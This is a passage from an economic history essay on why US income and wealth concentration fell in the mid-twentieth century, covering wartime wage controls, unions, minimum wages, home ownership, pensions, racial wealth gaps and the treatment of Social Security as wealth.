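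The larger difficulty is that the data start in 1960, after most of the mid-century levelling. American figures for the following years are mixed. Congress cut the top rate from 91 percent in 1963 to 70 percent in 1965, so a manager in the top bracket could keep more than three times as much of any raise. Yet the top 1 percent's share of wages was 5.2 percent in 1962 and 5.1 percent in 1970. It then rose to 6.1 percent by 1978. Hungerford notes that the top rate on earned income was limited to 50 percent during that decade. Perhaps pay customs took years to adjust, or perhaps 70 percent was still high enough to discourage bargaining. Pay was a small part of the very richest people's income, so this mechanism can explain little of the fall in wealth concentration.

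### Did income only move out of sight?

If high personal tax rates led owners to leave income in their companies, tax returns would show a fall in the top income share even if the rich were as rich as ever. *Pareto's Limits* (Geloso and Toda, 2024) credits this objection to Auten and Splinter, among others. Suppose an owner takes her company's $1 million profit as dividends in 1928 but leaves it in the company in 1955. Her tax returns show her income from the business falling from $1 million to nothing. When Congress later cuts personal rates below the corporate rate, the income reappears on her returns, and the top share seems to rise. On this view, the top share was higher at mid-century than tax returns suggest.

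Income did move in this way. Piketty and Saez agree that tax changes can have large effects on reported income for a few years, but argue that most of the long-run change was real. Their most convincing evidence comes from estates. Profits that a company keeps make its shares more valuable, and the estate tax applies to the full value of the shares, including gains that the owner never realised. If the rich had merely hidden their income inside companies, their estates should have kept growing with the economy, but the largest estates did not.

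Estates can understate wealth too. Courts often allow a lower valuation for hard-to-sell shares in a family firm, but in one study that Kopczuk and Saez cite, only about 6 percent of estates claimed such discounts, which averaged about 10 percent of the estate. Trusts are a bigger worry, because when children live on the income from a trust, their estates don't include its principal. But the income that a trust paid out did appear on the children's tax returns, and the wealth series that Saez and Zucman estimated from income on tax returns stays close to the estate series until 1976. So the objection is a good reason to doubt the exact level of the top income share in the 1950s, but a weak reason to doubt the fall in wealth concentration.

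*How Pronounced is the U-Curve?* (Geloso, Magness and colleagues, 2022) presents a separate challenge. Its corrected income series places more of the fall in the top share in the Depression and less in the war. Econlib's *The U-Curve Decline Was Less Than Many Economists Think* quotes the paper's call to reassess the supposed link with tax policy. A smaller wartime fall would leave less for wartime taxes to explain, but it wouldn't explain why the top share failed to recover after 1945.

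### Did taxes start the fall or prolong it?

Taxes did not start the fall in wealth concentration. More than half of the drop between 1929 and 1949 had happened by 1932, and until that year the top rate was about 25 percent for income tax and 20 percent for estate tax. The tax increases of the 1930s came too late to explain that early drop, and for most of the rich they were probably too small to matter much before 1940. An estate tax also works slowly. If one in 40 rich people dies each year, a new estate tax reaches only about a third of large fortunes in 16 years.

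The fall in top income shares is different, because much of it came during the war, when the tax on company profits cut into dividends. Taxes and wage controls were among its direct causes.

After 1945, taxes probably prolonged the fall in wealth concentration. Even allowing for some avoidance, effective rates were high enough to keep fortunes earning a 5 percent return from growing faster than national wealth, and roughly high enough for those earning 7 percent. How much taxes contributed depends on how fast everyone else's wealth was growing and how much the rich would have saved if they had paid less tax.

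## Why did wages become more equal in the 1940s?

Depression, war and taxes lowered top shares mainly by reducing what rich people owned and what their assets earned. Most Americans lived on their pay, and in the 1940s pay became much more equal too. Goldin and Margo (1991), in *The Great Compression*, gave this change its name. They compared the white man at the 90th percentile of wages, who earned more than nine tenths of the others, with the man at the 10th percentile, who earned more than only one tenth. The gap between the natural logarithms of their wages fell from 1.414 in 1940 to 1.060 in 1950. A gap in logarithms is a ratio in another form:

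e^1.414 = 4.1 and e^1.060 = 2.9.

The better-paid man earned about 4.1 times as much as the worse-paid man at the start of the 1940s and 2.9 times as much at the end. Economists call this a fall of 35 log points, where a log point is a hundredth of a unit on the logarithmic scale. For small changes a log point is about 1 percent, but a fall of 35 log points reduces a ratio by about 30 percent.

Wage gaps narrowed between men with more and less schooling, between older and younger workers, between regions and between occupations. They also narrowed among men who were alike in all these ways, such as electricians of the same age and schooling in the same region. A good explanation has to account for both changes.

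### Was the narrowing real?

The 1940 census recorded the wages of 1939, when the Depression was barely over. If the Depression had widened pay gaps, the 1940s might only have restored an older pattern. Goldin and Margo found evidence against this, since pay was no more unequal in 1939 than in the late 1920s. Some narrowing had happened earlier, though. In *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*, Goldin and Katz (1999) found that pay gaps narrowed at several points before 1950, and that education raised wages more in 1914 than in 1939.

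Prices could also distort measured inequality, as Geloso argues they do for the Gilded Age. If food and rent had risen fastest during the inflation of the 1940s, low-paid workers would have gained less buying power than the rise in their wages implies.

In *A Real Great Compression*, Frydman and Molloy (2024) checked whether wages also became more equal after adjusting for inflation. They used a survey of about 2,000 urban families from 1935–36 to work out what families of each education level, occupation and income bought. They then used historical price reports to calculate a separate inflation rate for each group. The rates were close because the groups divided their spending in similar ways, so gaps in real wages narrowed by about as much as gaps in dollar wages. The survey was urban, so the test doesn't cover farm workers, who were among the lowest paid.

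### Wage controls

President Roosevelt created the National War Labor Board in January 1942 to settle labour disputes before they stopped war production. Its members came from business, unions and the public. Its first decision gave workers at southern aluminium plants 7 cents more an hour, which closed a third of the gap with northern plants (Vickers and Ziebarth 2021, *The Effects of the National War Labor Board on Labor Income Inequality*). The Board said it would generally approve raises for workers on "substandard" pay, and warned well-paid workers not to expect their wages to keep up with prices.

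From 1943 the Board used a more formal system, setting a wage called a bracket for important jobs in each area. Employers could raise workers below the bracket up to it, but didn't have to. Workers already above it kept their wage but couldn't get a raise. Officials usually set the bracket 10 percent below the average wage for the job, or at the lowest level where wages clustered, but they had a lot of discretion. When the Board's California office reviewed 160 of its brackets, it found that 50 fit neither rule.

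Suppose five typists in a town earn 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 cents an hour. The average is 70 cents, so the bracket is 63 cents. If the employers give every raise the Board allows, the typists will earn 63, 63, 70, 80 and 90 cents. The best-paid typist will then earn 1.4 times as much as the worst-paid, down from 1.8 times, and no one will have taken a pay cut.

Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II*, used the same logic to estimate the largest effect the controls could have had. They took men aged 18 to 65 who had worked at least 40 weeks in 1939 and raised their hourly pay by 53 percent, the growth in production workers' pay up to January 1943. Then they raised anyone still below the bracket to it and left other wages unchanged. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles within an average occupation and county would then have fallen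 by 34 log points between 1939 and 1945, almost as much as the entire fall Goldin and Margo found. This overstates the effect if some employers didn't give the permitted raises, if some well-paid workers got around the freeze, or if wages would have narrowed anyway.

But the effect did not last. By 1949 the actual gap within the same occupations and counties was only about 5 log points smaller than in 1939. That figure is uncertain, because up to 30 percent of the earnings entries in the 1950 census file may be wrong. Still, pay gaps narrowed least over the decade in the occupations where the controls should have narrowed them most. Either employers never gave all the permitted raises, or the market undid them once the controls ended in 1945.

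The controls also don't fit the pattern of the narrowing between groups, because they could reduce regional pay gaps without reducing the gaps between occupations. They could have closed about a sixth of the pay gaps between states, and cut the North's pay advantage over the South from about 40 percent to 30. One bracket often covered several states, which allowed larger raises where pay was lowest. All the stenographers in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, for example, shared one bracket. But the Board tied each bracket to the average wage for that job, so the brackets could make pay more equal among typists and among machinists without narrowing the gap between the two.

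For this reason the controls did little for Black workers or workers with less schooling, who were concentrated in the worse-paid occupations. Among the men in Vickers and Ziebarth's sample, the earnings gap between Black and white workers shrank by about 15 percentage points between 1939 and 1949, or roughly 30 percent. The controls can explain at most a few of those points. The sample covers only office jobs and metal trades, and the Chicago region's records are missing, so the controls may have had a larger effect elsewhere.

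### War work, the draft and schooling

The war also changed which workers employers needed. According to *War Mobilization and the Great Compression*, 55 percent of the workforce moved into war production, the armed forces took more than 10 million young men, and millions of women, teenagers and older people took jobs. War factories mostly needed semi-skilled workers, and the draft took men from some occupations more than others. Together, these changes narrowed the wage gaps in both the lower and upper parts of men's wage distribution and in the upper part of women's. Wages at the bottom presumably rose because employers had to compete for workers. A warehouse labourer who could get a job in an aircraft plant would not stay without a raise.

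Vickers and Ziebarth cite a study of Social Security records that found earnings inequality fell most sharply between 1942 and 1944. This timing fits the labour-demand explanation, but the Board was setting wages in the same years, so timing alone can't separate the effect of demand from the effect of the controls.

Goldin and Margo attribute some of the narrowing to the war and the Board, but much of it to rapid growth in demand for unskilled labour while the number of educated workers was also growing fast. High schools had expanded greatly since the 1910s, and their graduates had gradually become a larger share of the workforce. Employers with many graduates to choose from don't have to pay much extra to hire one.

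Later data show that the supply of educated workers strongly affects their relative pay. In *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021) estimate that, between 1940 and 2014, a 10 percent rise in the number of college-educated workers relative to high-school graduates went with a fall of nearly 6 percent in their relative pay. The extra pay for schooling shrank quickly in the 1940s. Vickers and Ziebarth found that, among men with one year of work experience, those with some college earned about 17 percent more than high-school graduates in 1939 and about 4 percent more in 1949. In *Long-Run Changes in the US Wage Structure*, Goldin and Katz attribute a substantial part of the narrowing in wages between 1910 and 1950 to smaller pay gaps by education.

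Schooling can't fully explain the fall in wage inequality, however. The number of educated workers grows slowly, as each class of graduates replaces retiring workers, so it can't explain a sudden fall in two or three years. It also doesn't explain why pay narrowed among men with the same schooling. Collins and Niemesh (2018), in *Unions and the Great Compression of Wage Inequality in the United States*, note that a later study repeated Goldin and Margo's analysis with larger samples and found that narrowing among men with the same schooling was more important than Goldin and Margo had thought.

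### How the Wagner Act built up unions

Before the Wagner Act of 1935, employers could use almost any tactic to defeat a union, including punishing workers who promoted one. The Act banned many of these tactics, gave most private-sector employees the right to organise and bargain together, and required employers to bargain with their employees' unions. It also set up the National Labor Relations Board to run elections in which workers chose whether to have a union. The Act left out farm workers, domestic workers and government employees.

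Employers fought the Act in court until 1937, when the Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four. Unions then grew quickly, especially those in the new Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), which mainly organised factory production workers rather than skilled craft workers. According to *Research sheds light on how labor unions reduced income inequality*, from The Journalist's Resource, about 20 percent of strikes for union recognition succeeded in the seven years before the Act and 40 percent in the five years after it. A strike puts pressure only on an employer who can't easily replace the strikers, and AI may make them easier to replace.

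The war helped unions even more. They promised not to strike, and in return the War Labor Board often protected their membership. At firms with defence contracts, unions could enrol new workers automatically and have dues deducted from their pay. Between the late 1930s and the early 1950s, union membership rose from about 11 to 30 percent of nonfarm workers.

It isn't obvious that unions made pay more equal. In the 1960s the economist Milton Friedman, among others, argued that they might make it less equal, by raising the pay of workers who were already well paid and leaving others to compete for fewer jobs elsewhere. Whether he was right depends on which workers joined, but the census never recorded union membership, and the government's main labour survey did so only from 1973, when unions were already shrinking.

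### Who joined, and what they gained

Farber and colleagues filled the gap with opinion polls. Gallup had regularly asked people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union, and the economists combined more than 500 of its surveys from 1936 to 1986, with about 980,000 responses. The early samples were unrepresentative because Gallup wanted to reach voters, and so interviewed too few southerners, and because its interviewers often preferred to work in nicer neighbourhoods. The economists corrected for this by giving more weight to responses from underrepresented groups. The unions' own figures were probably worse, since the CIO privately concluded in 1942 that it had been reporting twice its real membership.

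Friedman's argument doesn't fit union membership from the 1940s to the 1960s. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling lowered a person's chance of living in a union household by about 5 percentage points, and white people were about 10 points less likely than others in the same state to live in one. Comparing people within states matters because unions were weak in the South, where many Black workers lived. But many unions treated Black members badly, and more than 100 local unions were still segregated in the early 1960s.

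Union households had incomes 10 to 20 log points higher than similar nonunion households, and this advantage hardly changed over eight decades. It was about 4 log points smaller for each extra year of school the household head had completed. Incomes also varied less among union households than among similar nonunion households, often less than half as much.

The higher incomes may not all be due to unions, because firms that pay well can pick the best applicants. One survey interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the gain it showed for households that joined or left a union was almost the same as the one Farber and colleagues found by comparing different households. But studies of workplaces where a union only just won or lost an election find little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that close votes probably happen where workers expect little from a union, so these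 results are weak evidence about other workplaces. This is plausible, but the best-controlled studies still don't support their estimate.

### How much of the narrowing did unions cause?

Farber and colleagues then estimated what incomes would have been without unions. They took only nonunion households and gave extra weight to those that resembled union households in age, race, education and state, so the group had the same mix of people as the whole country but nonunion incomes. The difference between the actual and reweighted distributions is the estimated effect of unions on their members. The table gives the results for household income between 1936 and 1968, in log points.

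| Gap between percentiles | Total fall | Fall due to unions | Share due to unions, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th and 10th | 18.8 | 8.7 | 46 |
| 90th and 50th | 10.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
| 50th and 10th | 8.6 | 6.8 | 80 |

Unions mostly raised low wages towards the middle, and they explain much less of the fall in inequality in the upper half of the distribution. They account for about a quarter of the fall between those years in the Gini coefficient, a broader measure of inequality that runs from 0 when all incomes are equal to 1 when one household has all the income.

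The calculation assumes that unions affect only their members' incomes. Unions could also raise pay in firms that want to keep them out, or lower nonunion pay by pushing more workers into nonunion jobs. Comparing national inequality with union membership from year to year captures these effects and implies that unions explain 35 percent of the fall in the Gini. But this estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time, so Farber and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. Comparing states year by year gives 14 to 17 percent.

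A third approach uses the policies that made unions grow. Farber and colleagues measured how many new members unions gained in each state through elections and large recognition strikes between 1935 and 1938, and how much defence work each state received between 1940 and 1945. In states with more of either, union membership rose more and inequality fell more. In later periods, changes in membership and inequality in these states did not differ from those elsewhere. The economists compared 1929 with 1938 and 1938 with 1947, which left out the worst of the Depression and the years of wage control.

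By this approach, an increase of 10 percentage points in the share of households with a union member lowers the richest tenth's share of income by 6.2 points. Their ordinary year-by-year comparison of states gives only about 0.4 points. The larger estimate seems likely to include something else that came with the New Deal or the war, such as demand for less-skilled labour in states with many defence contracts, though unions may have been far more powerful in those few years than later.

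The Korean War partly tests that suspicion. It also brought defence contracts, but without the Second World War rules that had helped unions, and states with more contracts saw neither more union growth nor a larger fall in inequality. This is good evidence that defence work alone didn't narrow incomes, although the Korean mobilisation was smaller. Farber and colleagues don't consider the approach conclusive by itself, and they urge extreme caution in applying its results to other periods.

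Collins and Niemesh compared 467 local labour markets. They wanted to avoid using actual local union growth, which might itself respond to local inequality, so they estimated each area's exposure to unions from its industries in 1940. Suppose union membership rises nationally by 40 percentage points in steel and 5 points in shops. A town with 60 percent of its workers in steel and 40 percent in shops has an exposure of

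(0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 5) = 26 points,

while a town with 10 percent in steel and 90 percent in shops has an exposure of 8.5 points.

*Unions and American Income Inequality at Mid-Century* (Collins and Niemesh, 2019) reports that in places one standard deviation more exposed to unionization, the gap between the 90th and 10th wage percentiles fell by an extra 7.2 log points during the 1940s, or 32 percent of the average local fall. The method only explains why the gap narrowed more in some places than in others, so this doesn't mean that unions caused 32 percent of the national fall. The result holds after allowing for war contracts, the skills of local workers and regional trends, and there is no sign that firms or skilled workers left the more exposed places.

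Collins and Niemesh don't try to separate the effect of unions from that of the War Labor Board, because unions often won their raises through the Board. This is probably the right approach to the 1940s. Wage controls and unions both narrowed pay gaps in the lower half of the distribution, and to some extent they were one policy.

### Minimum wages

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 probably did little to narrow wages in the 1940s. Its minimum was 30 cents an hour around 1940, and production workers' pay rose by about half in the next three years, so market wages soon overtook it. Even the War Labor Board's higher wartime minimum of 55 cents rarely mattered; Vickers and Ziebarth found that the Board's wage brackets were usually above it already.

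The 1938 Act also excluded many of the lowest-paid workers. It did not cover farms, restaurants, hotels, schools, hospitals, nursing homes or laundries until Congress extended the minimum wage in 1966. The extension, which Derenoncourt and Montialoux studied in *Minimum Wages and Racial Inequality*, set a minimum of $1 an hour in the newly covered industries from February 1967. These industries employed about a fifth of American workers but nearly a third of Black workers.

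Derenoncourt and Montialoux compared earnings in the newly covered industries with earnings in those covered since 1938. The two groups had moved in parallel before the reform. In 1967, earnings in the newly covered industries rose 5.3 percent relative to the others, and the difference lasted through the late 1970s. A separate calculation from hourly wages gives a similar figure. About 16 percent of workers in these industries had been earning less than the new minimum wage, and the law raised their pay by 34 percent on average, or 5.4 percent when averaged over all workers in these industries.

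The effect was almost twice as large for Black workers as for white workers. Within the new industries, Black workers had earned 25 log points less than white workers with similar education, experience and hours, and afterwards the difference was close to zero. Across the whole economy, the racial earnings gap fell from 53 log points in 1966 to 41 in 1968 and 27 in 1979. Better schools and the gradual enforcement of civil rights law can't easily explain why nearly half of that fall came in the first two years. Derenoncourt and Montialoux estimate that the extension explains more than 20 percent of the gap's fall from 1965 to 1980.

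They also compared states without their own minimum wage law, where the reform mattered most, with other states, and found almost no effect on employment. The data rule out job losses among Black workers larger than 2.4 percent for each 10 percent rise in average wages. Bailey, Juster and Stuart (2020), in *The Economic Impact of a High National Minimum Wage*, studied the same law using differences in regional living standards and industries. They agree that wages rose sharply and that total employment fell only modestly, but find significantly larger job losses among African Americans. If they are right, the earnings gap among people with jobs narrowed more than the income gap among all adults.

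The reform came two decades too late to explain the 1940s, but it shows that a wage floor can quickly narrow a large pay gap if it is high relative to normal pay and covers the industries where the lowest-paid people work. The 1938 law did not cover those industries.

### Why the narrowing outlasted the war

The government dropped its wage controls in 1945, but the ratio between high and low wages stayed fairly stable through the 1950s and 1960s. Goldin and Margo think the gap stayed narrow for the same reasons it had shrunk. Employers still wanted unskilled workers, and the number of educated workers kept growing. By 1985, the gap among white men had widened back to its 1940 level.

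The controls may also have changed what people thought was fair. The economist Lester Thurow argued in 1975 that the wage differences of the war years had become embedded in the labour market. Vickers and Ziebarth tested this by comparing places where the Board had set a high bracket, relative to the pay of the poorest workers, with places where it had set a low one. A high bracket left more room for raises at the bottom. If those raises had become customary, the pay of low-paid workers there should have stayed closer to that of middle earners.

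Instead, where the bracket was one standard deviation higher, low-paid workers in 1960 were about 18 log points further below the middle than they would otherwise have been. The effect faded and had disappeared by 1980. The comparison can't rule out a change in custom that was the same everywhere, such as a new view of how much managers should earn. But it is evidence that the Board's raises for low-paid workers did not last.

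Unions are a better explanation for the lower half of the distribution. They outlasted the controls, and their share of employment held roughly steady for about 20 years after Congress limited their activities in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. Collins and Niemesh find that the places most exposed to unions in the 1940s still had smaller increases in inequality by 2000, long after private-sector unions had begun to shrink. Farber and colleagues find no sign that states with more union members grew more slowly. Higher pay at the bottom also gave families more to save, which helped spread the ownership of wealth.

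### Pay at the very top

Most of this evidence covers people between the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it reveals little about the top 1 percent of earners, whose share of all wages also fell sharply during the war. Piketty and Saez attributed that fall to the wartime wage controls. However, Frydman and Molloy (2011) studied top executives, whose median pay fell by almost 30 percent (34 log points) relative to average earnings between 1940 and 1949. They concluded that government salary limits and taxes had at best a modest effect during the war. The growing power of unions and a shrinking pay gap between executives at large and small firms mattered more.

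Some of the apparent fall in wage inequality also came from a change in how income was classified. Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco (2024) point out in *Top Earners and the Great Compression* that corporate tax rates rose sharply from 1938 and that many businesses became partnerships. A lawyer or manager who had earned a salary from a corporation then earned a partner's share of the profits, and dropped out of the wage statistics without becoming any poorer. They estimate that the usual figures overstate the fall in wage inequality during the 1940s by about 30 percent.

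This can be reconciled with the tax advantage of leaving profits in a corporation, because that advantage mattered most to the few owners in the top income tax bracket. In 1939 a wage earner needed only about $5,000 a year to be in the top 1 percent, and at that income he paid a low personal rate. Avoiding the corporate tax could therefore be worth more to him than sheltering his income from the personal tax.

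Even a real fall in executive pay made little difference to the largest fortunes, because their owners lived mainly on capital income. Unions could affect these owners by winning workers a larger share of what companies earned. Farber and colleagues estimate that a 10 percentage point increase in union membership raised the labour share by about half a point in their year-by-year comparison of states, and by 3.3 points in their comparison based on the Wagner Act and war contracts. These estimates are too far apart to show how much income unions moved from owners to workers, though both are positive.

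## How did ordinary households come to own a larger share?

Higher pay in the lower half of the wage distribution let more families save. In Saez and Zucman's series, the bottom 90 percent of families' share of all wealth was about 20 percent in the 1920s, 16 percent in the early 1930s and 35 percent at its peak in the mid-1980s.

A share can rise that far because the top loses wealth or because everyone else's wealth grows faster. Suppose the bottom 90 percent own 20 of 100 units of wealth and the top tenth own 80. For the split to become 35 to 65, the top tenth must lose 54 percent of its wealth if the bottom 90 percent gain nothing, or the wealth of the bottom 90 percent must grow by 115 percent if the top tenth loses nothing. The same shift takes 55 years if the wealth of the bottom 90 percent grows 1.4 percent a year faster than that of the top tenth.

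Most of the gain went to families between the middle and the top tenth. The bottom half of households own almost nothing after debts, and held 1.1 percent of wealth in 2010. Income gains were divided similarly. In *Examining the Great Leveling*, Fisher-Post (2020) used tax tables and an old survey of family incomes to estimate who gained within the bottom 90 percent. The poorest half gained during the Second World War but soon lost much of that gain, while the next 40 percent kept theirs.

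Saez and Zucman attribute the rise in the bottom 90 percent's wealth share to housing and, more importantly, to pensions. They measure wealth net of debt, and the share fell after the mid-1980s as families borrowed more. Their figures before 1962 assume that each group's fraction of all housing stayed constant. If home ownership was spreading to less wealthy households in those years, the true rise was larger than they report.

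### Longer loans and more home owners

Before the 1930s, a typical American mortgage lasted about five years and covered about half the price of the house. Many borrowers paid only interest and needed a new loan when the old one ended. When banks stopped lending in the Depression, many of these families lost their homes.

In 1934, Congress created the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) to insure mortgages. The borrower paid a small premium, and if he defaulted, the FHA covered the lender's loss. In return, lenders offered loans of up to 80 percent of the price, which the borrower repaid in equal monthly instalments over up to 20 years. Congress later allowed longer terms. Repaying $4,000 at 5 percent interest costs about $75 a month over five years and about $26 a month over 20 years.

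Under the GI Bill of 1944, the Veterans Administration guaranteed part of a Second World War veteran's mortgage, so many lenders asked for no down payment. The agency had backed about 2.4 million home loans by 1952.

In 1940, 43.6 percent of American households owned their homes, and by 1960, 61.9 percent did. Buying with a long loan could build wealth quickly. A family that bought a $5,000 house in 1939 with $1,000 of its own money, and borrowed the rest on the terms above, owed about $2,500 ten years later. If the house's price rose as fast as Lampman's index for buildings, the house was then worth about $10,400, and the family's stake had grown from $1,000 to $7,900. Inflation accounts for much of this growth, but even in 1939 dollars the stake had more than quadrupled.

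Cheaper loans were probably not enough by themselves. The home ownership rate was 47.8 percent in 1930 and lower in 1940, six years after the FHA began. It rose quickly only after people had found jobs and saved for a down payment during the war. The new loans then let them buy earlier in life, and with less money, than the old loans would have.

### Pensions and the tax code

The tax code favoured saving through an employer's pension plan. The employer could deduct its contributions from taxable profits, the fund paid no tax on its returns, and workers owed tax only when they drew their pensions.

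Suppose a worker pays 20 percent tax throughout her life and savings earn 5 percent a year. If her employer pays her $1,000 in wages, she saves the $800 left after tax, pays tax on the return each year and has about $2,600 after 30 years. If the employer puts the $1,000 into a pension fund instead, she has about $3,460 after tax, a third more.

This tax advantage mattered little to most workers until they began paying income tax during the war. The war also gave employers reasons to offer pensions. Wage controls limited raises but allowed reasonable pension contributions, and for a company paying the wartime tax on excess profits, a dollar put into a pension fund cost shareholders 20 cents or less. Private plans covered about 15 percent of private-sector workers in 1940 and about 41 percent in 1960. The Revenue Act of 1942 also denied the tax advantage to plans that favoured highly paid staff,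 which spread the benefits more widely.

Pension funds took decades to become large. *Long-Term Trends in U.S. Wealth Inequality* (Wolff and Marley, 1989) combines estate tax records with national totals of household assets. Its totals imply that pension funds made up about 0.3 percent of household wealth in 1929, 6 percent in 1962 and 12 percent in 1983. Pensions can therefore explain little of the levelling in the 1940s, but more of the bottom 90 percent's gains after 1960.

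### Did wider ownership cause the levelling?

Waldenström argues that ordinary families' homes and pensions did more to reduce wealth concentration than wars or taxes, and he points to a change in what wealth consisted of. In his figures for Western countries, as reported by the Independent Institute, housing and funded pensions rose from about 25 percent of private wealth in 1890 to over 70 percent in 2010. The rest was mostly farms and businesses.

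Wolff and Marley's figures allow a test for the United States. The table combines their asset totals with their estimates of the top 1 percent's share, which include pension funds, and adjusts for population and consumer prices. Each group's average assets in 1929 are set to 100.

| Real assets per person | 1929 | 1949 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 100 | 74 | 156 |
| Everyone else | 100 | 129 | 247 |

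The changes in wealth from 1929 to 1972 fit Waldenström's thesis. The richest 1 percent had about 50 percent more wealth in 1972 than in 1929, while everyone else's wealth was almost two and a half times its 1929 level. But the top share fell only between 1929 and 1949, from 36.7 to 25 percent. Losses at the top alone would have lowered it to about 30 percent, and gains by everyone else alone would have lowered it to about 31 percent, so the two mattered about equally. Losses explain more of the fall if Lampman's older totals are used. After 1949 both groups roughly doubled their assets, and the top share rose slightly to 26.8 percent.

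Wider ownership does not explain the decline of the largest fortunes well, because it cannot make a rich family poorer in absolute terms. Saez and Zucman estimate that the average wealth of the richest 0.01 percent of families, after inflation, was half as large in 1980 as in 1929 and did not regain its 1929 level until 1988. They think the New Deal's taxes and financial regulation are the most likely explanation.

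Waldenström's best evidence is still the similar fall in other Western countries. In a 2024 interview with Human Progress, *The Rise of Wealth Equality in the West*, he adds that concentration in Europe has stayed near its low level of the 1970s, even though houses and shares have become much more expensive. The FHA and the GI Bill can't have caused a change that also happened in Sweden and Britain. But they may have sped it up in the United States, and European governments had their own housing and pension policies.

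### Who was left out

Federal housing policy shut out most Black families. In its manual, the FHA told appraisers to mark down neighbourhoods where Black families lived or seemed likely to move in, and recommended deeds that barred sales to Black buyers. The GI Bill made no distinction by race, but a veteran still needed a private lender to approve his loan. In Mississippi in 1947, according to a magazine survey, Black veterans received two of the more than 3,200 loans that the Veterans Administration had guaranteed. Congress did not ban racial discrimination in housing loans until 1968.

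Between 1940 and 1960, home ownership rose from about 46 to 64 percent among white households and from about 24 to 38 percent among others, most of them Black. Many Black families became owners, but the gap between the groups widened. Black families' houses could also be worse investments. *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of ten northern cities which found that changes in rents and house prices, as neighbourhoods went from white to Black, eroded the value of Black families' homes.

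Derenoncourt and colleagues used census records, southern state tax reports and later household surveys to build the first continuous series on the racial wealth gap. In 1860, when most Black Americans were enslaved, white wealth per person was nearly 60 times Black wealth per person. The ratio fell to 10 to 1 by 1920 and 7 to 1 by the 1950s, and is about 6 to 1 today.

Arithmetic explains much of this pattern. Suppose one group has $60 per person and another has $1. If all assets rise in price by 10 percent, they have $66 and $1.10, and the ratio is still 60 to 1. If each person then saves another dollar, the ratio drops to 32 to 1. If the groups instead start with $60 and $6, the same changes lower the ratio only from 10 to 1 to 8.8 to 1. Saving narrows a huge gap quickly at first and then more and more slowly, while price rises narrow it only if the poorer group owns the assets that rise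 most.

After 1980 the wealth gap between white and Black households widened. Housing makes up almost two thirds of Black households' wealth, and few of them have much money in shares, which have risen in price five times as much as houses since 1950. Derenoncourt and colleagues estimate that if both groups had saved at the same rates and had the same capital gains since Emancipation, the ratio of white to Black wealth would still be 3 to 1. The unequal start therefore accounts for a large part of the gap, and unequal conditions since then account for the rest.

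Derenoncourt and colleagues cite research on the Cherokee Nation, where Black families received land after Emancipation and the racial wealth gap later became smaller than in the rest of the South. But another economist's model suggests that even the promised "40 acres and a mule" would have raised Black wealth per person to at most half the white level.

### Is Social Security wealth?

Social Security was the most widely shared claim to future income that the New Deal created, though until the 1950s it excluded most farm and domestic workers, and therefore many Black workers. Wolff and Marley estimated the value of its promised benefits and added it to household wealth. The last row of the table shows that value as a percentage of all other household wealth.

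| Percent | 1929 | 1939 | 1949 | 1962 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 percent's share, without Social Security | 36.7 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 26.8 |
| Top 1 percent's share, with Social Security | 36.7 | 33.4 | 20.5 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Promised benefits relative to other wealth | 0 | 13 | 29 | 41 | 48 |

Counting Social Security as wealth makes the fall in concentration from 1929 to 1972 about 16 points instead of 10. Wolff and Marley warn that the value of the promised benefits is very sensitive to their assumptions.

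The most important assumption is the discount rate, the interest rate used to convert future payments into a value today. Suppose a 45-year-old expects a pension of $20,000 a year for 20 years, starting at 65. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that pension is worth about $94,000 today. At 1 percent, the same pension is worth about $296,000.

Real interest rates fell by about that much between 1989 and 2019, so the choice of rate strongly affects the measured recent trend. Catherine, Miller and Sarin (2025), in *Social Security and Trends in Wealth Inequality*, value promised benefits at $7.2 trillion in 1989 and $40.6 trillion in 2019. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the top tenth's share of wealth rose by 9.5 percentage points over those years if Social Security is excluded, but by only 1.7 points if it is included. If the government later cut all benefits by 40 percent, the rise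 would be 4.3 points.

Ash and Karamcheva (2026), in *Social Security and the Distribution of Family Wealth*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper, find a smaller effect on the trend than Catherine and colleagues do. Both groups add a risk premium to the interest rate because future benefits depend on average wages, which makes them risky. Catherine and colleagues hold the premium constant, while Ash and Karamcheva estimate it for each survey year and find that it rose as interest rates fell, which slowed the growth in the value of the benefits. Counting Social Security lowers their estimate of the top tenth's share of wealth in 2022 from 69 to 60 percent and removes about half of the increase in wealth inequality since 1989, as measured by the Gini coefficient. It also raises the median wealth of Black families from 19 to 36 percent of the white median.

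Saez and Zucman don't count Social Security as wealth because it is a promise of future government transfers, like Medicare or public schooling, and they see no clear place to draw the line once one such promise is included. These promises also have no market price. Catherine and colleagues reply that the benefits pay for retirement just as private savings do. They point out that if Congress let workers put part of their contributions into personal accounts, measured wealth inequality would fall even if inequality in total wealth, including Social Security, did not.

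Social Security should count as wealth when the question is how well people can live in old age, because leaving it out makes most American families look far poorer than they are. But nobody can sell a Social Security benefit, leave it to heirs or use it to vote on how a company is run, so it matters little for measuring who controls the economy. Some proposals to give citizens shares in AI firms would likewise provide only an income, while others would provide ownership.

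## Did breaking up trusts and regulating finance reduce concentration?

Homes, pensions and Social Security made ordinary households richer but gave them little control over large companies. Reformers had tried since 1890 to limit those companies' power through antitrust law, and in the 1930s Congress added new rules for banks, stock markets and electric utilities. The effects of these laws on companies are much easier to show than any effect on the wealth of the rich.

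### Large firms and large fortunes

A market is concentrated when a few firms make most of the sales. Concentrated markets and concentrated wealth can each exist without the other. A telephone monopoly may have a million small shareholders, and ten landlords may own all the land in a country where many small farms compete.

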